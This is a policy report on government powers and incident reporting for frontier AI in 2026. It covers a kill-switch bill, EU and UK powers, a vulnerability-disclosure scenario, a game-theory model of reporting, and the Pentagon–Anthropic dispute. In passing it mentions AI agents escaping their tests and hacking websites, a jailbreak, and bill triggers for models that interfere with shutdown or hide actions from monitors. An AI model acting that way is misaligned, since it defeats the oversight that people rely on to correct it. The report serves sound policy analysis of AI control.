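On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Lieu and Moran presented it as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the Fable dispute. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in the Fable dispute.

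Lieu's website carries a draft of U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dated July 13. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It lists responses of increasing severity:

1. slow the model down, or limit its users or computing power;
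2. disable or restrict one of its capabilities;
3. suspend it;
4. shut it down.

Companies could also move work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted such targeted measures. The classifier that settled the Fable dispute restricted a single capability, so officials might have tried that remedy before a ban if a law had offered these options. Under the draft, the department would only have to consider requiring this range of measures, but any emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

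The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and a request left unanswered for five days would count as refused. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

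The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident." An incident is covered if a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, if the model interferes with a shutdown or hides its actions from a monitor, or if its developer loses control of it. The Fable jailbreak probably meets none of these conditions, because a person tricked the model and nobody reported any harm.

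The bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, but the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but they would have to win that argument during the emergency. Congress could fix both problems by covering unreleased models and allowing a short, limited order when serious harm is imminent.

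Adam Thierer, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), doubts that the government could use such a power fast enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is a good reason to let developers act first, but it doesn't address what to do when a developer refuses to act. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the end of the year.

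### British and EU powers

The EU has more direct power over models than the United States does. The EU's AI Act, as Just Security explains, requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and fine providers that refuse. The Act sets out the kind of legal process that Anthropic found missing in June, but it is better suited to a dispute lasting weeks than to an attack lasting hours. Withdrawal from the EU market would also leave the model running elsewhere.

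Britain has no comparable law for frontier models, and UK AISI has no power to stop a model it has tested. In an extreme case, ministers could turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent and existing law inadequate. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19. The regulations could bind a developer's British offices and customers, but ministers would largely be unable to enforce them against a model running on American servers. British officials would therefore depend heavily on UK AISI's relationships with the labs.

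### The first 72 hours of a serious flaw

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday in April 2027, an engineer at an American developer reads an unreleased model's test transcript. The testers had asked the model to look for software flaws, and it found one in a free program that administrators use to control servers remotely. Anyone who knows the flaw can take over a server without a password. Banks, hospitals and phone companies use the program, which a few volunteers in several countries maintain.

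By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the engineers have confirmed the flaw on an isolated machine. They save the logs, stop the test and restrict the findings to a dozen people. The company makes all these decisions alone because nobody outside it knows about the flaw yet.

The head of security then has to decide whom to call. The volunteers come first because they have to approve the official repair, then Gold Eagle and the Commerce Department's testing centre. The law probably doesn't require any of these calls, because the model did what the testers asked and harmed nobody. The volunteers' security address is an email inbox that nobody reads until Saturday afternoon, so the process stalls almost immediately. Gold Eagle could shorten this delay by keeping private phone numbers for the people who maintain the most important free software.

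On Saturday evening, the volunteers have a draft fix, and the argument turns to when to publish it. The volunteers want to publish quickly because every user is exposed until they do. The large cloud companies want the fix before it is public, since attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. An intelligence agency may want a longer delay to find out whether a foreign service is already exploiting the flaw, or to exploit it itself. The developer and the volunteers can legally publish when they like, but they are reluctant to ignore the government, and its agencies are telling them different things.

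Getting a decision would probably take most of the time. One named official should speak for the whole government. If that official gives no written reason for delay within 12 hours, the developer and the volunteers should go ahead. They should publish immediately if attackers start using the flaw, because secrecy would then mainly protect the attackers.

On Sunday morning, a White House official asks the developer to pause the model, fearing that it will find more flaws or that someone will steal it. The company's chief executive can order this in minutes, but it is unclear whether any federal official can. The Commerce Department's testers cannot, an export order would only cut off foreigners' access, and Lieu's bill would not apply to an unreleased model under test. The company could fairly object that the model may be the quickest way to check the repair and look for the same mistake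 in other programs. A sensible compromise would be to pause training and all other hacking tests but keep one locked-down copy for the repair team.

The cloud companies and the largest banks install the repair on Sunday night. By 6 p.m. on Monday, the volunteers have published it, and CISA and the developer have issued the same warning. Many smaller hospitals will still take weeks to install it.

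### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A similar real case became public on December 2, 2026, when the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call in a joint statement, which Cloudflare posted on December 3.

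The companies did not name the affected systems or set deadlines for their products, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026). The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people not to underestimate the warning and said he could not yet give all the details.

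This was harder to follow because Anthropic had also published theoretical work on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards that people were now supposed to adopt. NDTV Profit could not tell whether the warning was about that research (*Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat*, 2026). A reader could easily have concluded that the recommended replacement was the broken part. British officials said that the warning and the research were separate, but markets were nervous by the end of the week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes it as a week of conflicting warnings.

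On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cleared up much of the confusion by explaining that each had found weaknesses in existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. A short Q&A on December 2 could have included the fact that the standards were unaffected without helping an attacker.

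The partnership got a sensitive finding from two rival labs to the government and produced a common recommendation, but its speed is harder to judge. The companies say they reported "promptly" but are withholding the dates of their discoveries, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. Unlike the volunteers in the invented case, they can't publish a quick repair, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to the new methods by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

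The NSA also asked both labs to suspend their cryptography research, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Like the developer in the invented case, the labs could decline the request. They appear to have continued the research, arguing that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

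### When to order and when to ask

An order is faster than persuasion when a company refuses to act. Officials had reportedly failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but the model was offline within hours of the June 12 letter. An order also helps a willing company explain to its customers why it has cut them off.

Repairing a model takes knowledge that the government mostly lacks. Anthropic's engineers built the Fable classifier, working with officials and the researchers who had found the jailbreak. Rozenshtein warned that the order could bar some of the foreign employees needed for the repair. Any future order should exempt vetted staff who are fixing the problem, whatever their nationality.

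Compulsion is also easier to abuse. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Requests can carry an implied threat too. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to agree. Written criteria would protect companies that cooperate as well as those that refuse. An article in Lawfare also warns that a scare like the one over Mythos can lead officials to demand far stricter rules than the problem requires. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do.

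Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Chatham House wants emergency powers that start under predefined conditions, allow temporary restrictions and remain subject to the courts. A workable version would begin with a request to the company and a deadline of a few hours. If the company refused and the danger met a published threshold, the lead agency could order the narrowest measure likely to work. The order would expire after perhaps three days unless independent testers confirmed the danger and a judge approved an extension. Lieu's draft sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken one could last until the department or a court reversed it.

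Such a power would still work only if a developer within the government's reach could carry out the order. If the dangerous model were open-weight or ran in a country that refused to help, officials would have to focus on warning the likely targets and helping them defend themselves.

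## How mutual suspicion delays a response

Officials cannot order or request a shutdown until they know about the danger. A developer that distrusts the government may delay reporting an incident, and an agency that distrusts the developer may withhold a warning. Both sides had new reasons for distrust in 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security and several companies disclosed serious incidents weeks or months late.

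### What each side fears

A developer's most obvious fear is that its own report will lead to a fine or a lawsuit, which safe harbours are meant to prevent. It also fears leaks, because it can't get a transcript back once a rival or a newspaper has it.

The fear that government might seize a company's technology became concrete on February 24, 2026. That day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its remaining limits on military use of its Claude models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He said that if the company refused, he would shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Political retaliation became a real prospect on February 27, when President Trump called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut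 jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

Officials worry that a developer will play down an incident or hide it, since hardly anyone outside the company can see what a model does in an internal test. They also have to consider that a developer might exaggerate a danger. A warning about a frightening new model advertises the model's power, and an alarmed government may respond with strict rules that large firms can afford and small ones can't. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry steers regulation to its own benefit. Anthropic has drafted its own federal safety bill, so when it warns of a danger, officials have some reason to ask who would benefit from the measures it proposes.

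Each side's precautions can look like bad faith to the other. An official who suspects a company is hiding something demands more documents, the company's lawyers start checking every sentence, and the slow, guarded answer seems to confirm the suspicion.

### A simple model of the choice to report

This model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of any real company's costs. It has one developer that has discovered an incident and one government that holds useful intelligence. The developer reports if

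C < qH + B

where:

- C is the cost of reporting, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity;
- q is the chance that the incident will come out anyway;
- H is the cost to the developer if the incident comes out after it stayed silent;
- B is the value of the help that the developer gets in return for its report.

Suppose C is 100, q is 0.3 and H is 200, so the expected loss from staying silent is 0.3 × 200 = 60. If the government accepts the report but offers little in return, B is 10. The developer stays silent because 60 + 10 = 70, which is less than C. If the government shares its intelligence, B is 50, and the developer reports because 60 + 50 = 110, which is more than C.

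The government shares intelligence only if the value of sharing it, V, exceeds the expected damage from a leak, which is 50. V is 80 if the developer reports, because officials and engineers can combine what they know, but only 20 if the developer stays silent. The government therefore shares only if the developer reports.

The table shows all four combinations. The developer's figure is its net cost, and the government's is its net gain or loss from sharing.

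| | Government shares | Government withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer reports** | Developer pays 50; government gains 30 | Developer pays 90; government gains 0 |
| **Developer stays silent** | Developer pays 60; government loses 30 | Developer pays 60; government gains 0 |

"Report and share" is stable because neither side can do better by switching alone. The developer's loss would rise from 50 to 60, and the government would give up its gain of 30. "Stay silent and withhold" is also stable. A developer that began reporting alone would lose 90 instead of 60, and a government that began sharing alone would lose 30. Both would be better off if they switched together, but neither wants to go first. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

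Whether the two sides cooperate depends largely on how much each trusts the other. With these numbers, the developer reports only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the government will share, and the government shares only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the developer will report. A developer that is 70 per cent sure does not report, even though it thinks the government will probably share.

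If legal protection brings C below 70, or better detection raises q above 0.45, the developer reports regardless of what it expects from the government. The government then has a reason to share, and the bad outcome disappears. But if C rises above 110 or q falls below 0.25, the developer stays silent even when the government offers full help.

Tougher penalties can discourage reporting. Suppose the government adds a fine of 50 for every incident, however it comes to light. That raises C to 150 and H to 250. The developer is certain to pay the fine if it reports, but has only a 30 per cent chance of paying it if it doesn't. It now compares 150 with at most 125, so it stays silent. If the fine applied only to incidents that a company had concealed, C would remain at 100, and the developer would report if it were at least about 38 per cent sure of getting help.

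The model treats reporting as a yes-or-no decision, but a real developer can also decide each day to wait. The developer might report only when exposure becomes likely, for example when an outside researcher starts asking questions.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and relations were good until autumn 2025. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without human control.

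The Pentagon then asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He publicly refused Hegseth's terms on February 26.

The next day, shortly after Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says this label is normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet told the company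 directly where the negotiations stood.

Hegseth made the formal decision on March 3, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted a say in operations and had questioned how the military used Claude in one of them. In court papers, he said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call it for permission whenever it needed an exception to the limits. The question about the operation came from an executive's remark to a contractor, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

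Much of this reasoning failed in the California case. The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that officials did not trust the company. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own views into a future model whatever its contract said. Lin pointed out that, under this argument, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected Anthropic. A developer has little reason to make concessions if they would not reduce the government's suspicion.

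Michael was still negotiating on March 4, a day after the designation, when he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Either he trusted Anthropic more than his memo suggested, or he was willing to accept the risk on the right terms.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
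|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Decision | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Officials' motive | Retaliation for public criticism | A response to failed contract talks |
| Effect | Strikes down the first designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

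ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's view, in dissent, that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

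The difference between the laws does not explain why the judges disagreed about motive. Lin's reading seems to fit the facts better. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years without alarming the Pentagon, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors were available. Anthropic's refusal to change the contract hardly justified forbidding contractors to do any business with the company when the Pentagon could buy elsewhere.

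The Pentagon's supporters think Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a vendor of essential military software creates when it reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, though he also says a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business. This uncertainty is a fair reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier.

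The Washington ruling could also affect other developers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ability to manipulate a product may now be enough for a designation. Every frontier developer trains its own models, so the government could make a similar argument against any of them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court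 has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force, though it does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

### What the dispute held up

Trump's order interrupted cooperation. Within days, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency had helped Anthropic build its nuclear filter, but it is unclear whether the pause affected the filter. The Treasury and other departments stopped using Claude. The ban lasted 27 days before Judge Lin suspended it on March 26.

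Anthropic announced Mythos 12 days later. If the ban had still been in force, civilian agencies would probably have needed an exception before using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. The White House might have granted one quickly, but officials would have spent the first days of a security scare arguing about whether they could use the model.

Anthropic talked to other officials despite its bad relations with the Pentagon. It briefed several agencies on Mythos before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and on April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. By May, the administration was defending the designation in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

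The simple model would not predict Anthropic's openness about Mythos, partly because it treats the government as a single actor. The White House and the NSA could deal with Anthropic while the Pentagon shunned it. Briefing the government on a model's abilities also does a developer much less harm than reporting its own mistakes, and it may win back some goodwill. Openness about Mythos is therefore weak evidence of how readily a developer in Anthropic's position would report an escaped agent.

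It is less clear whether suspicion played a part in the June dispute over Fable and Mythos. Cyber defenders lost access to Mythos for two weeks, but officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous a jailbreak was, and they might have disagreed even on good terms. The earlier quarrel may have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances, though that is only an inference.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials, including the former intelligence chief Avril Haines. They expect the Washington ruling to discourage developers from adopting safeguards and to limit the government's access to advanced AI. These predictions are plausible, but they are not evidence that any warning has already arrived late.

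### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Andrew Ferguson, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Five days after the Force's October 9 demand for immediate reports, the commission sent each company an information demand of more than 50 pages, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The commission asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, the day Anthropic publicly filed for its stock market listing, the commission demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

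The commission began its inquiry in the summer and made it public on September 30, before Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip. This timing suggests that the inquiry was not a trap, in which one part of government asks developers to admit failures so that another can gather the admissions, though a developer could easily see it that way. As of early November, the commission had taken no formal action against either company. It also had good reason to investigate, since Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists several cases in which OpenAI's agents escaped their tests, and some of those agents hacked government websites.

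In the model, an inquiry like this raises both C and q. A new report may add to the evidence against the company, but investigators who can demand the company's files may find the incident anyway. Anthropic found the murder tip on September 28, the inquiry became public two days later, and the company told the police a week after that. We can't tell from the dates whether the inquiry hastened the disclosure, slowed it or made no difference.

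Ferguson also told Reuters in September, according to Infobae, that reviews of the logs from these incidents showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own. A control incident by definition involves uninstructed actions, so a developer that reports one to CAISSI may contradict the head of the commission that is investigating the developer, and its lawyers will want time to word the report.

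The inquiry also covers the non-profit tester METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*), which both developers had used to analyse incidents involving their agents. Investigators have a legitimate interest in what METR found. But a company may hesitate to invite outside researchers if it expects the commission to demand their notes, and a small research group may be unable to afford lawyers. If fewer outsiders examine incidents, q falls.

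### How much of the lateness suspicion explains

The long delays that CNA described, and the breakouts that outside researchers found first, give officials reasons for suspicion too. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach only after the victim had made it public, and Anthropic began searching its old transcripts two days after OpenAI's explanation. This timing is consistent with companies waiting to act until exposure is likely, but also with companies not knowing what was in their transcripts until a competitor's incident showed them where to look.

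Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip, and for the first 72 nobody at the company had found it. Fear of the government can't have made the company delay reporting a tip it didn't know about, although such fear could make a company less eager to search.

That leaves nine days, or 11 per cent of the total. Anthropic could probably have called the police sooner, given how quickly it had notified hacking victims in July. Staff may have needed time to check the facts, or they may have given a false tip lower priority than a hacking case. They may also have worried about how Washington would react. The company's internal messages would show which of these reasons applied, and the Federal Trade Commission may by now have some of them.

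Telecommunications firms' wariness of the Cyber Safety Review Board is better evidence that fear reduces disclosure than the disclosures of 2026 are. AI developers seem likely to react similarly, but the 2026 disclosures do not prove it.

Delay on the government's side is even harder to detect, because a developer usually never learns of a warning that an agency withheld out of distrust. The paused nuclear work shows that officials will follow political orders to interrupt joint work with a company, but not that they withheld an urgent warning.

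### Remedies

The government could begin by separating the officials who help developers from those who punish them. At present it combines the two roles. Michael, who wrote the memo describing Anthropic as hostile, is also designing the process labs will use to report incidents to the government. Anthropic would therefore report its mistakes through a system designed by its main opponent in the administration, while Ferguson's commission investigates the company for similar mistakes.

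A better arrangement would send the reports to CAISSI, with a legal bar on passing them to enforcement or procurement staff. The bar should be in a statute, because CAISSI's independence from the White House is in doubt. This would not entirely remove the fear of retaliation, since every agency involved answers to the same president.

Regular joint exercises could give each side more confidence in the other. If practice made the developer in the model 80 per cent sure of getting help instead of 70, the developer would start to report without any change in the law. But senior leaders need the practice most. Anthropic's staff and the Pentagon's had worked together well for two years before the break, which came from the president, the defence secretary and the company's chief executive. An exercise for technical staff would not have tested the relationship between those leaders. In a more useful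 exercise, cabinet officials and chief executives would practise handling a serious incident at a company that is suing the government.

Staff exchanges would help each side interpret the other's behaviour. An official who has worked at a lab can tell a slow legal review from a cover-up, and an engineer who has worked at an agency knows which office is likely to reply. But exchanges can make officials too sympathetic to a company, especially if they hope to work there later. Barring them from that company's cases for a year or two after they return would reduce the problem, though it would not protect anyone from a political quarrel like the one in February.

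Independent detection works even if neither side trusts the other. Organisations can keep logs that show when an agent has entered their systems, cloud companies can look for unusual activity, and outside researchers can study the traces that agents leave. Officials could then compare a developer's account with someone else's and more easily recognise an exaggerated danger. To protect this source of evidence, the Federal Trade Commission could ask the developer for documents first and turn to evaluators such as METR only if the developer failed to provide them.

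The prospect of outside detection gives developers much less reason to report near misses that never leave the lab, because q may be close to zero. When q is zero, the developer in the model reports only if C is less than B, so C has to be below 50 even when the government gives full help. Reporting of these events therefore depends almost entirely on legal protection and useful help.

Binding promises from both sides could also help. Developers could commit to reporting within a fixed time, preserving their logs and warning victims. The government could commit to answering each report within two days, keeping reports out of contract disputes, and giving a company written reasons and a chance to respond before restricting its business. Each side would need a way to enforce these terms. Trump's June memorandum promises help but includes no way to enforce that promise, so it is unlikely to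 persuade a company that already doubts the government.

The government would need an emergency exception to any rule requiring a hearing before it acts, and the Anthropic cases show that the wording would matter a great deal. Judge Lin ruled that officials should have given the company a hearing first. The majority in the Washington case excused them because of the urgency, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Congress could require officials to state the emergency in writing and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

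A contract will not reassure an official who expects the other side to cheat. The Pentagon's remaining fear was that Anthropic would hide something in a future model, and the sensible response is to test the model. According to the evidence in the California case, the Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested every new version of Claude before using it.

### The case for keeping some suspicion

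Too much trust would weaken oversight, because officials who believe what developers tell them have less reason to check. In the model, part of q comes from officials looking for incidents themselves. If trust led them to look less and q fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the developer would compare 100 with 90 and stay silent even if the government shared everything.

Officials may also overlook problems at a company they depend on. An agency that uses Mythos to defend its networks has a reason not to offend the model's maker. Similarly, ministers in RAND's European exercises hesitated to act against a developer that the state had funded. Such dependence can grow without bad faith. A partnership should therefore include people whose job is to doubt the developer's account and who gain nothing from good relations with the company.

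Developers should also keep some suspicion of government. A company that trusted the government completely might hand over users' conversations whenever an agency asked, or drop a safeguard because an official cited national security. Anthropic's refusal damaged its relations with the Pentagon, but it also made public a question about surveillance that might otherwise have been settled in a private contract.

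Suspicion does the least damage when officials apply it equally to all developers. Katsas's principle of judging what a company does, regardless of why, would be a reasonable basis for checking every frontier developer, but the Pentagon did not apply it equally. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, yet it singled out Claude's developer, which had criticised it. If officials tested every developer's claims by the same method and penalised only concealment and false reports, developers could expect checks without taking them as accusations. That would require more testers than CAISSI now appears to have.

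## Sharing information about frontier AI with allies

An allied government that wants to know about a dangerous American model depends on both the developer and the US government, and either can refuse. In 2026 Britain lacked access to Anthropic's most capable models twice within three months, although it runs what NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the best-funded government agency for testing such models.

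### What allies need and who can withhold it

Allies may need six kinds of information, and the owner and the obstacles differ for each.

| Information | Usual owner | Main obstacles | Use to an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and technical signs of attack, such as network addresses | Victims, developers and cyber agencies | Classification and originator control, if spies supplied them | Blocking an attacker within hours |
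| Incident facts | The developer | Trade secrets and fear of lawsuits | Judging whether the same thing could happen at home |
| Evaluation results | The tester, often with a say for the developer | Trade secrets, classification of weapons findings, fear of revealing a lead | Deciding how serious a threat is |
| Test methods | Testing institutes | Classification, and the risk that developers train models on leaked questions | Running its own tests |
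| Model access | The developer | Export controls, fear of theft, commercial rivalry | Finding flaws in its own systems and checking the developer's claims |
| Forecasts of coming capabilities | Developers and intelligence agencies | Fear of revealing a lead, commercial rivalry | Preparing before a model is released |

The most urgent information is often the easiest to release. A bank under attack needs the attacker's network addresses immediately, and these reveal little about anyone's model. Model access can take months to arrange and is most useful before a crisis, while defenders still have time to fix the weaknesses they find. If governments negotiate all six kinds of sharing as one package, a dispute over model access can delay the release of network addresses.

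Even vague forecasts are useful. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. An allied government can plan around that without knowing what any lab is training. A precise forecast would help it more, but rival companies could also use it to anticipate a launch, and a foreign spy in the ally's ministry could learn from it how far ahead the Americans were.

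### Originator control in practice

Intelligence agencies share secrets on the condition that whoever supplied a piece of information decides who else may receive it. This makes them more willing to share, because a source's safety does not depend on a foreign official's judgement, but it also slows every later step in passing the information on.

Suppose a third country tells the NSA that criminals are using a stolen AI model to attack payment systems, and the NSA tells GCHQ, its British counterpart. Before GCHQ can warn a bank, it needs consent from the NSA, which in turn needs consent from the third country. If each consent takes four hours, the bank gets the warning eight hours after GCHQ did.

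Governments take breaches of the rule seriously. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London published seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The US government had warned that publication could harm intelligence sharing, and Parliament later limited what courts could disclose in such cases. After the Manchester bombing in 2017, American newspapers published leaked evidence, and British police stopped sharing material on the case with US agencies for about a day. A similar leak in the first hours of an AI attack could lead a government to stop sharing information with an ally when that ally most needed help.

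An agency can avoid much of the delay by agreeing in advance how far recipients may share its information. Cyber responders already do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels. Red restricts a message to the people who receive it directly. Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green lets them share it with the wider security community, and clear lets them share it with anyone. The labels don't apply to classified material, so someone still has to write an unclassified version. GCHQ could then pass a warning labelled green to a bank within minutes.

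Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, has given police and companies in several countries practice at sharing information under pressure. After its Europol exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology called for better-chosen go-betweens, which suggests that sharing slowed partly because participants didn't know whom to approach. This problem would be worse in an AI incident, because a police officer's usual contact at a software company may know nothing about the model.

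Agencies also sometimes delay on purpose. In July 2021 criminals attacked customers of Kaseya, an American software company, and forced hundreds of Swedish supermarkets to close. The FBI obtained a key to unlock the victims' files, but withheld it for almost three weeks while it planned an operation against the gang with other agencies. The gang went offline before the agencies acted. An agency watching an AI attacker would face the same choice between helping victims now and catching the culprit later. Allies should agree beforehand how long one of them may withhold information while another's hospitals are under attack.

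### How allies gained and lost access to Mythos

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. In early April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, mostly American, through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. UK AISI was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Other allies had to ask for access. On April 21, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have it so that a few large American companies would not gain an unfair advantage (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)).

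Japan's three largest banks sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the US government. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that their officials met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on May 12, and that the American side signalled it would look favourably on their request. A day later, a source told Reuters that the banks could expect the model in about two weeks (*Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026). An allied bank's access to a private company's product thus already seemed to depend partly on a US cabinet member a month before any export order.

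The EU first approached Anthropic directly. In May, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency with access to Mythos (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

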